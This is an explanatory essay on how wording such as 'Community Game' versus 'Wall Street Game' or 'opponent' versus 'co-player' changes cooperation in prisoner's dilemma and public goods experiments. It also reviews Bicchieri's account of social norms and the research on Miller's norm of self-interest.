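# How the language of self-interest and cooperation affects behaviour in economic games

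## The games, the frames and what counts as a social norm

An economic game is an experiment in which people make choices that decide how much money they and others earn. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use such games to study when people will cooperate at a cost to themselves. People playing the same game for the same money cooperate more when the instructions are worded in some ways than in others. A frame is a way of describing a choice that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged.

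Buchter, Mønsted and Lehmann (2020), in *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm*, gave one game to three groups in three vocabularies. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Buchter (2020), in *Promoting Social Norms via Microeconomics Teaching*, her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, set out the wording in full. The individualist and collectivist versions ran in parallel:

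| | Individualist terminology | Collectivist terminology |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle of the study | "A study on rationality" | "A study on cooperation" |
| The other player | "your opponent" | "your co-player" |
| Term from game theory | Defecting is "rational" | Cooperating is "optimal" |
| Practice questions | Which choice earns you the most points? | Which choice earns the two of you the most points in total? |
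| Question after each round | Was a random participant's choice rational or irrational? | Was it optimal or suboptimal? |

The neutral version used the phrase "the other participant" and no technical terms, and its questions covered both individual and joint earnings. All three versions called the two moves "cooperate" and "defect", so one move had a friendly name even in the neutral version.

The payoffs were the same in every version. Game theorists write them as T > R > P > S. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the player who cooperated. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and your own points written first, the game looks like this:

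| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, you earn nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting. Defecting earns you one point more in either case, so you don't need to guess what the other player will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

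Cooperating, however, always adds a point to the joint total. The total is 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if he defects. Both vocabularies therefore describe the points accurately, but they draw attention to different sums and apply approving words to different moves. "Rational" is still a simplification, as Buchter acknowledges, because a rational player in game theory pursues whatever he prefers, which need not be his own money.

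The public goods game involves the same conflict in a group. Four players receive 20 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 points and the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each player ends with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all 20 points while the other three contribute everything receives 24 from the pot and ends with 44, while the others end with 24 each. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, state that in general the return to each player on a contributed point must be below one, so that the contributor loses, and above one divided by the number of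 players, so that the group gains.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a recipient who starts with nothing. The recipient has no move, so a dictator who cares only about money keeps everything.

In a review of the experiments, Capraro and colleagues report that many people cooperate and give in these games even when they meet a stranger only once, although a player who cared only about money would do neither. They also report that gifts in the dictator game cluster at nothing and at half the sum. These results leave room for a game's wording to raise or lower cooperation.

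### Four things that researchers call framing

The simplest frame is a label frame, which changes only the game's name. For example, an experimenter can call the same prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* uses the term more widely, for any meaningful label that presents a game as something from real life.

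An experimenter can also rename the players or their actions, for example by calling the other person a "partner" or an "opponent", or by labelling the two moves "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. Individualist and collectivist terminology is mostly this kind of change, but the versions in the table above also include a subtitle, a short lesson in game theory, and practice questions that make players calculate one sum rather than the other. An experiment that changes all of these together can show that they have a combined effect, but not which of them produced it.

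Another kind of frame presents the dictator's choice as giving or taking. In the usual dictator game, the dictator holds the money and may give some away. In the "take" version, the recipient holds it and the dictator may take some. This is only a change of frame because both versions allow the same final divisions. It is easily confused with a change to the game itself, such as the one the economist John List made in an experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe. List let dictators take a dollar from the recipient as well as give. This added a new possible outcome, so any change in generosity could be a response to the new option rather than to the wording.

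Outside the study of games, "framing" usually means describing a risky choice in terms of gains or losses. People choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the experimenter describes the certain outcome either as "200 people will be saved" or as "400 people will not be saved". The textbook finding is that people prefer the certain outcome when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, this pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions include the positive half of the information, the negative half or both. The person making these choices has no other player to think about, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the name of the game may also change what a player expects the other to do.

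Names for the game, and names for its players and actions, are the subject here.

### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

A name can hint at what people usually do in a situation and what they think of those who do otherwise. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her account of social norms from beliefs of this kind. In her definition, which Buchter quotes from the 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

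1. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they believe (a) that enough others follow it and (b) that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative expectation. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person. Only the person's own estimate counts, and it may be wrong.

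A norm can exist without anybody following it, since people may have the conditional preference even when the condition isn't met. An observer who only counts how often people comply can therefore miss the norm. People may even go out of their way to avoid situations where it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported, hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey.

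The conditional preference separates social norms from moral ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few people would accept "all my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for murder. Social norms also differ from conventions such as driving on the left. Once a driver expects others to keep left, self-interest is reason enough to do the same. A player who expects others to cooperate can still gain by defecting, so a norm of cooperation also depends on the normative expectation.

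Expecting someone to cooperate can mean predicting that they will or believing that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms uses "normative expectation" for beliefs about what others think one should do. Buchter and colleagues asked players which move they thought the other player expected them to make, and a player could read that question either way.

Bicchieri argues that a norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, even though the monetary payoffs stay the same. On a scale from 3 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst, a player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 2. Defecting against a cooperator falls to 1, because it now means letting down someone who had a legitimate claim on the player, and cooperating with a defector stays at 0. The player now does best by matching the other player's choice.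 Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both be stable, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect.

A rule can meet the two conditions without being generous. A player may know the rule "choose whatever earns you the most" from business or an economics course, believe that most people follow it when money is at stake, and believe that they expect him to follow it too. If he follows it for those reasons, he is following a social norm, the norm of self-interest. He may also know a rule of cooperation and be just as ready to follow it when he thinks others do.

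On the account Buchter takes from Bicchieri, which of two such rules a player follows depends on how the player classifies the situation. People sort a new situation by its likeness to familiar ones, and each familiar type comes with a script, a stored idea of who does what. A prisoner's dilemma between strangers looks somewhat like a joint project and somewhat like a market deal. The word "co-player" suggests a joint project, while "opponent" suggests a contest. Psychologists have good evidence that people classify situations this way. The link to norms is less secure because, as Buchter notes, nobody had run a controlled experiment on how changing a script changes a norm.

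There is better evidence that two norms can apply at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms describes an experiment by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. When the two started with equal sums, reciprocity and equality both called for a return payment, and most receivers made one. When the sender started with twice as much, reciprocity still called for a payment but equality called for keeping the money. Most receivers kept it, apparently choosing the norm that left them with more money.

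The definition of a social norm leaves room for a norm of self-interest, even though Bicchieri introduced norms as solutions to games like the prisoner's dilemma, where they restrain self-interest. Players in these games already have an incentive to defect without a norm, but Buchter argues that a pattern that begins in self-interest can later acquire normative expectations. Buchter also notes that Bicchieri herself refers to a norm of self-interest, and Bicchieri accepts that some norms, such as those behind honour killings, seem to provide no collective good. Whether people actually follow a norm of self-interest is an empirical question. Counting defections can't answer it, because players may defect out of greed, out of fear or to follow a norm. Researchers have to find out what players expect, and whether their choices change when their expectations do.

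### Conditional cooperators, repeated play and changing partners

Players who want only their own points defect no matter what they expect others to do, while those who want only the largest total cooperate regardless. A conditional cooperator cooperates if they expect enough others to cooperate. A follower of a cooperative norm is a conditional cooperator who also cares what others expect of them.

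If the numbers in the ranking above measure how much such a player values each outcome, and *p* is the chance he gives to the other player cooperating, then cooperating is worth 3*p* to him and defecting is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more once *p* exceeds one half. He defects at 45 per cent and cooperates at 55 per cent, so a word that moved his estimate by ten points could reverse his choice without making him any kinder or greedier. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig‐Schmidt, 2010) summarises the general idea as "frames influence beliefs, beliefs influence motivations".

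Beliefs also change with experience, so it matters how often people play and with whom. In a one-shot game, a player chooses once and his partner has no later round in which to respond, as a fixed partner does in repeated play. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and will then defect in every later round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains you one point now but loses you one point in each later round. Even a completely selfish player therefore has a reason to cooperate if he expects more than one further round, which is the case when the chance of another round, after each round, is above one half.

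That reasoning fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so selfish players defect there. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure cooperation later, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Real people rarely play this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the game, the mathematician John Nash replied that this did not show that defecting is irrational when the game is played once, and that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

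Experimenters who want to study wording without this complication often change partners between rounds. Buchter and colleagues told their players that they would meet a new participant in each of ten rounds, so players could not reward or retaliate against earlier partners. They could still learn from them, however. A conditional cooperator who meets three defectors in a row will expect less cooperation from the fourth player. Bicchieri similarly describes cooperation in repeated games as a default rule that people begin with and drop when it proves costly.

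## The belief that people are and should be self-interested

Bicchieri's definition allows for a norm of self-interest, and the social psychologist Dale Miller argued in 1999 that Western societies have one. In his essay *The norm of self-interest* (reprinted as Miller, 2001), he proposed that people in these societies believe self-interest "both is and ought to be" a powerful influence on behaviour. He argued that this belief leads them to act and speak as though they cared more about their material interests than they do.

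"Self-interest" here means concern with one's own material interests, chiefly money. If a looser definition counted giving to a stranger as self-interested because the giver enjoys it, every act would be self-interested and nobody could overestimate how common selfish motives are. Buchter uses the term "narrow self-interest" for caring only about one's own monetary gain, which is close to Miller's meaning.

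The philosopher Petri Ylikoski has reconstructed the argument in detail. As Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, presents it, it runs roughly like this:

1. People hold a folk theory of motivation, according to which money strongly drives choices and attitudes follow material interests. They apply it mainly to others, and they don't treat their own unselfish motives as evidence about anyone else.
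2. Because they expect others to be selfish, they hold back themselves. Someone willing to cooperate sees little point in doing so alone and does not want to be a sucker.
3. People who design institutions concentrate on stopping selfish people from exploiting them, and give little thought to arrangements in which people could show other motives.
4. Selfish behaviour comes to look normal, and then proper. People readily believe a selfish reason and suspect an unselfish one, so they give selfish reasons for what they do, or do nothing if they can't find one.
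5. Everyone else sees the selfish choices, hears the selfish reasons and takes both as confirmation of the folk theory.

Miller accepts that people care about money. He claims that the norm makes them act on that concern more often than they otherwise would.

People's knowledge of themselves does not support the folk theory. Psychologists speak of pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately differ from what they think is typical, and each thinks he is the exception. Miller argues that people learn the theory from instruction and everyday experience, including economics courses, sayings such as "ethics pay", and political ideologies in which the pursuit of private gain serves the common good. Buchter traces the idea that private gain serves the common good to Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the eighteenth century that private vices bring public benefits, and to Adam Smith's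 defence of self-interest. This idea gives people a reason to think that they should be self-interested, as well as that they are.

### How far people overestimate the self-interest of others

Miller and his colleague Rebecca Ratner tested the first step in 1998. In one of their studies, students said whether they would give blood for nothing and whether they would do it for $15, and estimated how many of their peers would. The blog Experimental History gives the results:

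| | Without payment | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants willing to give blood | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| Their estimate for their peers | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

The 10-point difference was not statistically significant, yet the students expected payment to raise the share of other people willing to donate by 30 points. Their main mistake was to underestimate the share who would donate unpaid by 31 points, compared with 11 points for those who would donate for payment.

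In another study, Miller and Ratner looked at restrictions on smoking, in which smokers have a personal stake. They compared how much being a smoker affected people's views of the restrictions with how much others thought it did. Participants again overestimated the influence of self-interest.

The original samples were small, but Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) replicated the finding in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*. They preregistered their plans and repeated both studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. They report the size of the error as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For blood donation, *d* was 0.59 in one sample and 0.57 in the other, and for smoking policy it was 0.75 and 0.84. A finer measure of how much people smoked gave similar results. They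 also measured communal orientation, roughly how far a person feels responsible for other people's needs, and found that it did not predict who would make the error.

These experiments show that what people say about themselves differs from what they say about others, but it is less clear which is wrong. Experimental History points out that only about 3 per cent of people donate blood, so the 63 per cent who said they would do it for nothing were using a loose definition of "willing". If some people want the $15 but prefer not to say so, their answers understate the effect of payment.

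Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found evidence of this kind of self-flattery in 2000. They asked people to predict how they and their peers would behave when moral and selfish concerns conflicted, and compared the predictions with the behaviour of people who actually faced the choice. According to Ylikoski, participants predicted their peers' behaviour fairly accurately but overestimated how much moral concerns would influence their own. Their predictions about specific other people were also too favourable, which suggests that people in general are bad at judging individual cases.

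Epley and Dunning did not think they had refuted Miller and Ratner. They suggested that people overestimate self-interest when its rewards are remote, as in the earlier studies, and judge it correctly when the rewards are immediate, as in theirs. A meta-analysis cited by Experimental History gives some independent support to the students who said that $15 would make little difference. It found no conclusive effect of payment on blood donation, although the underlying studies are weak. Self-flattery is less of a concern in the smoking study, because people can report an opinion directly but can only predict whether they would donate.

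People's belief that they are better than others can also be mistaken for a belief about motives. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse* reports a survey of about a thousand people during the Covid-19 pandemic, who rated how far they and their peers had limited their behaviour. On average, respondents rated themselves slightly higher for doing so to avoid infecting others (5.24) than to avoid being infected (5.14). They rated their peers the other way round, at 3.40 and 3.48. Miller would predict this pattern, but the differences between motives are tiny compared with the gap between self and peers. Respondents mostly thought that other people had done less, rating them more than 1.6 points below themselves on both questions.

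Trust games provide better evidence, because they involve real choices about money. One player decides whether to entrust a sum to another, who can then return a share or keep it all. Ylikoski reports that typically 80 to 90 per cent of second players return a share, while first players expect only 45 to 60 per cent to do so. People who underestimate the second players in this way refuse to trust them and lose money as a result.

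Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute the error to the feedback people get. You find out if you trust someone who cheats you, but if you refuse to trust someone honest, you never learn what they would have done. Ylikoski extends the point to contracts. When two partners are bound by a contract, each can put the other's good behaviour down to it, and neither learns whether the contract was needed. Even a perfectly rational person could remain too cynical in these conditions, because they never see the evidence that would correct the belief.

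### Hiding an unselfish motive

Miller also claims that people treat self-interest as the proper motive, beyond expecting it of others. His evidence comes largely from the reasons people give for their actions. *The norm of self-interest*, a blog post about Miller's essay of the same title, describes one of his examples, a study in which volunteers explained their work mainly by what they got out of it.

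According to Miller, people have a good reason for saying that they help because it is fun or good for their reputation. Nobody suspects a person who admits to a selfish motive of lying, whereas a person who claims an unselfish one may be hiding something. Evidence of real generosity need not weaken the belief that people are self-interested. Clayton Critcher and Dunning found in 2011 that people usually accept selfish behaviour at face value but reinterpret apparently unselfish behaviour until it fits a selfish motive.

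John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner applied the idea to charity in 2002. Charities often raise more when they offer donors a small product, such as a candle, than when they just ask for money. The donors don't need the candle and wouldn't buy it in a shop. Holmes and his colleagues proposed that it lets donors treat their donation as a purchase, which they called an "exchange fiction". This would let donors act on compassion without admitting to it or feeling bound to help again.

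Later experiments confirmed that offering a product raises donations but cast doubt on the original explanation. Barbara Briers and her colleagues found very similar results when they offered no product and only suggested an amount to give. Donors may therefore be using the price of a candle to judge how much is appropriate. Another team, led by Brent Simpson, explained the original results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Neither team claimed to have refuted the norm of self-interest, but the candle experiments are no longer good evidence for it.

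Ratner and Miller (2001) observed that people's material interests are more closely related to what they do for a political or social cause than to what they think of it. Many people without a stake share the opinions of those who have one but do not act on them. Ratner and Miller argued that these people hold back because they feel that "it is not their place" to act, whereas the usual explanation is that only people with something to gain care enough to spend their time. They called what these people lack "psychological standing", by analogy with the American legal rule that a person who asks a court to review a government decision must show that it has injured them or will do so.

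The correlation between stakes and action could arise because people act when they have something to gain, or because those without a stake hold back, thinking their support is unwelcome. One way to tell these explanations apart is to give people with no stake a clear sign that their support is welcome. If Ratner and Miller are right, more of them should then act, although they still have nothing to gain. That result could also have causes other than a norm of self-interest. A man may hesitate to speak at a meeting about women's health because he thinks it presumptuous to speak for women, even if he does not believe that people ought to look after themselves.

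Anger at someone who breaks the supposed norm is equally hard to interpret. The blog post on Miller's essay retells a story from the autobiography of Richard Randerson, a New Zealand clergyman. In 1968 he proposed that the clergy forgo their annual pay rise, because he and his wife lived comfortably on his current pay. The proposal was unpopular, and a trade unionist sent Randerson his own photograph from a newspaper, with a bullet hole drawn on the forehead. The blogger takes this as punishment for publicly breaking the rule of self-interest. But Randerson recalled that he had been speaking to men who supported families on a single income. They had an ordinary reason to object to a proposal that would cost them money.

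### Whether a theory of self-interest can make itself true

In 2005, the management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton extended the argument from everyday belief to economic theory, claiming that economics makes people more self-interested by assuming that they are. In their account, the theory changes institutions when managers who accept it introduce incentive pay and internal competition, which give employees selfish reasons for what they do. The theory also affects norms, because people come to see its assumptions as proper. It spreads further through language, because people use the terms of economics without asking whether the assumptions behind them are true. They complained, for example, that the picture of a firm as a market had displaced that of a firm as a community or family.

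They relied on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, an initially false belief that causes people to act in a way that makes it true. In Merton's classic example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

The best evidence for the institutional route comes from experiments with payments and fines. Schwartz (2012), in *Crowding Out Morality*, describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in Israeli day-care centres, where parents collected their children late about a quarter of the time. The centres introduced a small fine, and lateness almost doubled by the sixteenth week. It was still high four weeks after the centres abolished the fine. Schwartz interprets this as a change in how parents saw lateness, from a wrong to a service with a price. Gneezy and Rustichini noted that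 parents may instead have expected a harsher penalty, such as expulsion of the child, until the fine showed them how small the penalty was. Their data fit this explanation too.

Schwartz also describes a Swiss survey in which 51 per cent of respondents were willing to have a nuclear waste dump in their community. When the researchers offered other respondents about six weeks' average salary each year as compensation, only 25 per cent agreed. They then raised the offer by half for those who had refused, and all but one refused again. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who ran the survey, concluded that the offer of money had crowded out a sense of civic duty.

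Both cases change what people stand to gain or lose, so they are not frames in the sense used here. They show that an institution designed for selfish people can make people behave more selfishly, but not that a word or a theory can do so while the payoffs stay the same. Schwartz himself denies that believing a false theory is enough to make it true. His example is the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that rewards control nearly all behaviour. Skinner was largely right about factory work, because factory owners had already divided it into tasks so tedious that wages were the only reason left to do them.

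Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss answered Ferraro and his colleagues in *Organization Science*. The working-paper version, *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (2008), accepts that theories change behaviour but argues that objective reality and human nature limit which ones can do so. Much of the dispute is about the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price. After the formula appeared, prices on the Chicago options exchange moved towards its predictions. Ferraro and his colleagues call this the clearest demonstration of a self-fulfilling theory. Felin and Foss reply that traders adopted the formula because it came closer than its rivals to what options were really worth, and that an arbitrary formula would not have had the same success.

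They also ask why only some assumptions of economics seem to have come true. Economists have long assumed that people know all their options and the consequences of each, but people have not gained this knowledge as a result, and cannot gain it by believing that they have it. This limits which assumptions can come true through belief, but self-interest is well within the limit because anyone can decide to keep more of the money.

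On human nature, Felin and Foss draw on research into expectations, including experiments that gave teachers false information about their pupils' ability. These false expectations have small effects, which fade as pupils show what they can do. People's expectations of each other are also fairly accurate to begin with. Felin and Foss conclude that self-interest may be a real human motive that economists have described, and that firms adopt incentive pay because it attracts talent and increases effort.

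Their case is strongest where the facts do not depend on what people believe about them, as is mostly true of a pupil's ability. Cooperation often does depend on beliefs, because conditional cooperators act on what they expect of others. An expectation about them can therefore be both accurate and self-fulfilling. Whether new information corrects a false belief also depends on the situation. Players who keep meeting new partners can learn that strangers cooperate more than they expected, but someone who never trusts anybody with money does not find this out.

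Miller's thesis is compatible with this reply because he never claimed that self-interest was an invention. The disagreement is about how much a shared belief in self-interest strengthens a motive that everyone agrees is real. Research on teachers and pupils gives some reason to expect that the belief has little lasting effect.

### One norm or several things

Ylikoski thinks it is justified to call this a norm, because people share expectations about appropriate conduct and feel disapproval when they depart from them. Yet he finds the idea ambiguous. Miller says the norm "exists in Western cultures", which could mean the United States, Europe as well, or only the American students who took part in most of the studies. It is also unclear whether the norm is supposed to be absent elsewhere. In 2005, Joseph Henrich and his colleagues compared how people from different cultures played anonymous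 games, and their results seem to suggest that Westerners are among the most generous people in the world. This is hard to explain if the norm is strongest in rich capitalist societies.

Ylikoski proposes to drop the question of whether the norm exists and to ask how strong it is in a given community or situation. He would measure several things separately:

- how firmly people believe the folk theory;
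- in how many settings it affects what they do;
- how many of the supporting mechanisms, such as the fear of exploitation, are at work;
- how many unselfish reasons people can give without arousing suspicion.

These can vary independently. A community might be cynical about motives and still accept "I wanted to help" as an explanation.

Experiments could test each part of the theory. If it is right, people should behave less selfishly once they learn that unselfish motives are common, or once they blame themselves less for having been cheated. Ylikoski warns that such experiments are difficult and that the mechanisms overlap, so removing one may not change behaviour while the others remain. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always attribute a null result to the mechanisms that the experiment left in place.

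The replicated finding that people overestimate the self-interest of others supports only part of what a social norm requires. It shows that people have an empirical expectation about how others behave. For a social norm, they must also believe that others expect them to be self-interested, and prefer to be so for that reason. A man who overestimates how many people cheat on their taxes may still consider cheating disgraceful and pay in full, in which case he isn't following a norm of self-interest. If he starts to cheat because he is tired of paying for everyone else, his expectation has changed his behaviour without any belief that he ought to be selfish.

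The blood-donation study contains a hint of the opposite norm. Many more people say they would give blood than ever do, most likely because they think the generous answer reflects well on them. If they believed people ought to follow their material interests, they would have little reason to exaggerate their generosity. The volunteers who played down their concern for others seem to have felt pressure to appear self-interested. Both pressures can exist if the motive people consider proper varies with the setting.

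Ylikoski moves towards this view when he suggests that Miller put too much weight on theories about ultimate human motives. He thinks the larger influence may come from features of a situation that make some concerns seem legitimate and others out of place. For example, a person may haggle hard over a used car but refuse payment for helping a neighbour start a car, without changing his opinion of human nature.

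## What happens when the same game gets a different name

Researchers can test Ylikoski's suggestion, that a situation makes some concerns seem legitimate and others out of place, by changing only a game's name. Eiser and Bhavnani did something close to this in 1974, a quarter of a century before Miller's essay. They told some players that a prisoner's dilemma represented "international negotiations" and others that it represented "economic bargaining". The first group cooperated more.

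### "Community" and "Wall Street"

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) asked whether a player's reputation or the name of the game better predicts what the player will do. Their first experiment involved 48 male undergraduates at Stanford. Resident assistants, who help run the university's dormitories and knew the men, predicted whether each would cooperate or defect. The men then played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, with the same partner throughout. The game was called the "Community Game" for half of them and the "Wall Street Game" for the other half.

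The journalist Matthew O'Brien reports in *These 2 Words Will Make You More Selfish* (2013) that 67 per cent of players cooperated when the game was called the Community Game, and 33 per cent when it was called the Wall Street Game. Resident assistants failed to predict which men would cooperate and which would defect.

The second experiment was conducted in Hebrew. Trainee pilots in the Israeli Air Force played five rounds, and their instructors made the forecasts. Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of study notes on the article, gives the names as the "Kommuna Game" and the "Bursa Game" (*bursa* is Hebrew for "stock exchange"). A reader's summary, *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), puts the difference in first-round cooperation at 30 to 40 percentage points or more in both countries. Cooperation then fell under both names but stayed higher in the community version.

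The first round is the clearest test of the name's effect, because from the second round on, players also respond to what their partners have just done. One early defection can reduce a pair's cooperation under either name. The name can therefore affect later rounds indirectly, through its effect on the first moves.

O'Brien thinks that the Wall Street players wanted to finish ahead of their partners, even if it meant earning less themselves. The experiment cannot show this, because a player who cared only about his own money would also defect if he expected his partner to defect.

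The forecasters also underestimated the effect of the name. Liberman and colleagues had them predict choices under one name and then under the other, which made it obvious that the name might matter. Even so, according to the reader's summary, their predictions differed between the names by only 15 to 20 points, about half the real difference. In a separate questionnaire, people who predicted their own and others' moves made the same mistake. Drawing their attention to the two names reduced the error but did not eliminate it. An observer who makes this mistake will see people defect in a "Wall Street Game" and conclude that they are selfish. On Ylikoski's account, such misreadings help the folk theory of motivation persist.

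Character may still matter, even though the predictions failed. The resident assistants knew how the men behaved in a dormitory, which may be a poor guide to how the men would treat a partner in a game for money. With only 48 players, the study could also easily have missed a weak link between reputation and choice. Researchers who measure people's preferences directly do find a link. To measure social value orientation, for example, they ask people to make a series of choices that divide money between themselves and somebody else. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, cite earlier research in which people who gave more weight to the other person's money were also more likely to cooperate in public goods games.

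Both experiments compared one suggestive name with another, so they cannot show which name changed behaviour. "Community" may have raised cooperation, "Wall Street" may have lowered it, or both may have happened. O'Brien guessed that the effect came mostly from "Wall Street". Testing that guess requires a group of players who get no suggestive wording.

### What players make of a game without a name

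Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, included such a group. They recruited 809 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had each play a single prisoner's dilemma. Some read a neutral description. Others read that they were on a team with the other player, that the two could jointly protect themselves against losses, or that they were competing with the other player by setting prices in a market.

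Engel and Rand also varied how much it cost to cooperate. A player who cooperated always gave the other player 20 cents, at a cost to himself of 8 cents in one version and 16 cents in the other. Their regression results imply the following rates of cooperation, with about a hundred people behind each figure:

| Description of the game | Cooperating costs 8 cents | Cooperating costs 16 cents |
|---|---|---|
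| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| On a team | 73% | 48% |
| Jointly protecting against losses | 77% | 39% |
| Competing in a market | 57% | 39% |

The market description lowered cooperation by about 15 points or more in both versions, and the team description made no significant difference in either. Engel and Rand conclude that people who get no context supply their own, and that their players supplied a cooperative one. Experimenters use neutral wording to avoid framing their players' choices, but if Engel and Rand are right, players who get neutral wording frame the choices themselves.

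The "protection" wording also describes a joint effort, yet when cooperating was expensive, it lowered cooperation below the neutral level by as much as the market wording did. Engel and Rand suggest that talk of losses made players more sensitive to the risk that the other player would defect.

Their market story also does more than rename the game, because two sellers who cooperate on prices in a real market are colluding against their customers. Some players may have defected to follow the norm that honest sellers compete on price, rather than out of greed.

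The finding that the team wording did not raise cooperation is fairly solid. With both versions combined, the margin of error allows for a rise of at most six or seven points. Engel and Rand accept that heavier or more emotional wording might raise cooperation above the neutral level, though they expect that equally heavy competitive wording would lower it further. Misunderstanding does not explain the main result. Before playing, people answered questions about which choices would earn each player the most, and 39 per cent got at least one wrong. Those people cooperated more than the rest, but when Engel and Rand excluded them, the market wording still lowered cooperation and the team wording still did not raise it.

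Equal rates of cooperation are only indirect evidence that players saw the neutral game as teamwork. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling asked players what the game reminded them of. They began with a class of mathematics students in Sweden, who read an abstract description of a public goods game. Common answers included teamwork, investments, gambling and paying taxes.

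Eriksson and Strimling then ran online studies with Americans. Each player in a group of four had 100 units, and the experimenters would double the pot. In the largest study, 528 people had a one-in-ten chance of playing for real money, at 10 cents a unit. Some read about "The Teamwork Game", some about "The Paying Taxes Game", and the rest about a game with no name. Most of those in the unnamed game said whether it reminded them of teamwork or taxes, some before and some after choosing. The table gives the contributions of people who answered after choosing, next to those of people who saw a name:

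| | Average contribution out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "The Teamwork Game" | 58.6 |
| No name, and the game reminded the player of teamwork | 56.6 |
| "The Paying Taxes Game" | 49.9 |
| No name, and the game did not remind the player of teamwork | 48.5 |

In the unnamed game, 76 per cent of players thought of teamwork unprompted, and they contributed about as much as players who read the word. Among those who answered before choosing how much to contribute, 80 per cent thought of teamwork, and they contributed 52.7 units on average, against 39.1 for the others.

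These figures suggest why friendly wording might have less effect than hostile wording. Suppose that three quarters of players already think of teamwork, and that thinking of it raises a player's contribution by 8 units. A label that made the remaining quarter think of it too would raise the average contribution by 2 units, while a label that stopped everyone from thinking of it would lower the average by 6. Engel and Rand's team story may have had little effect because most of their players already thought of teamwork without it.

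Unlike people who thought of teamwork, people who thought of taxes unprompted did not contribute significantly more or less than others. But people who played "The Paying Taxes Game" contributed as little as those who had not thought of teamwork. Eriksson and Strimling infer that the name lowered contributions by keeping players from thinking of teamwork. In 2013, a Japanese team led by Toshio Yamagishi had found a similar pattern in several two-player games. Players who thought the games resembled collaboration cooperated more, while thinking they resembled business deals made no difference.

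The associations players report may not affect how they play, since generous people may simply be quicker to think of teamwork. Yamagishi's team found that the link between associations and behaviour held regardless of players' social value orientation, which counts against this explanation. Eriksson and Strimling also tried to change the associations by adding one sentence to the description of an unnamed game. They told some players that people commonly put in all their money and others that people commonly put in none. The game reminded 79 per cent of players of teamwork after the generous version and 63 per cent after the selfish one. When money was at stake, the generous version raised contributions by 14.1 units, and they estimated that 3.6 of those units came from the change in associations.

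That estimate is the weakest part of their case. The added sentence told players directly what others do, which gives a conditional cooperator a reason to contribute more regardless of what the game reminds him of. Eriksson and Strimling used a statistical method to separate this effect from the effect of the association, but the method works only if nothing else influences both what a player thinks of and what he contributes. Their evidence for the effect of the names is better because they assigned the names at random. The difference between the two names was 16 units when people only imagined playing and 9 units when they might be paid, and the smaller difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

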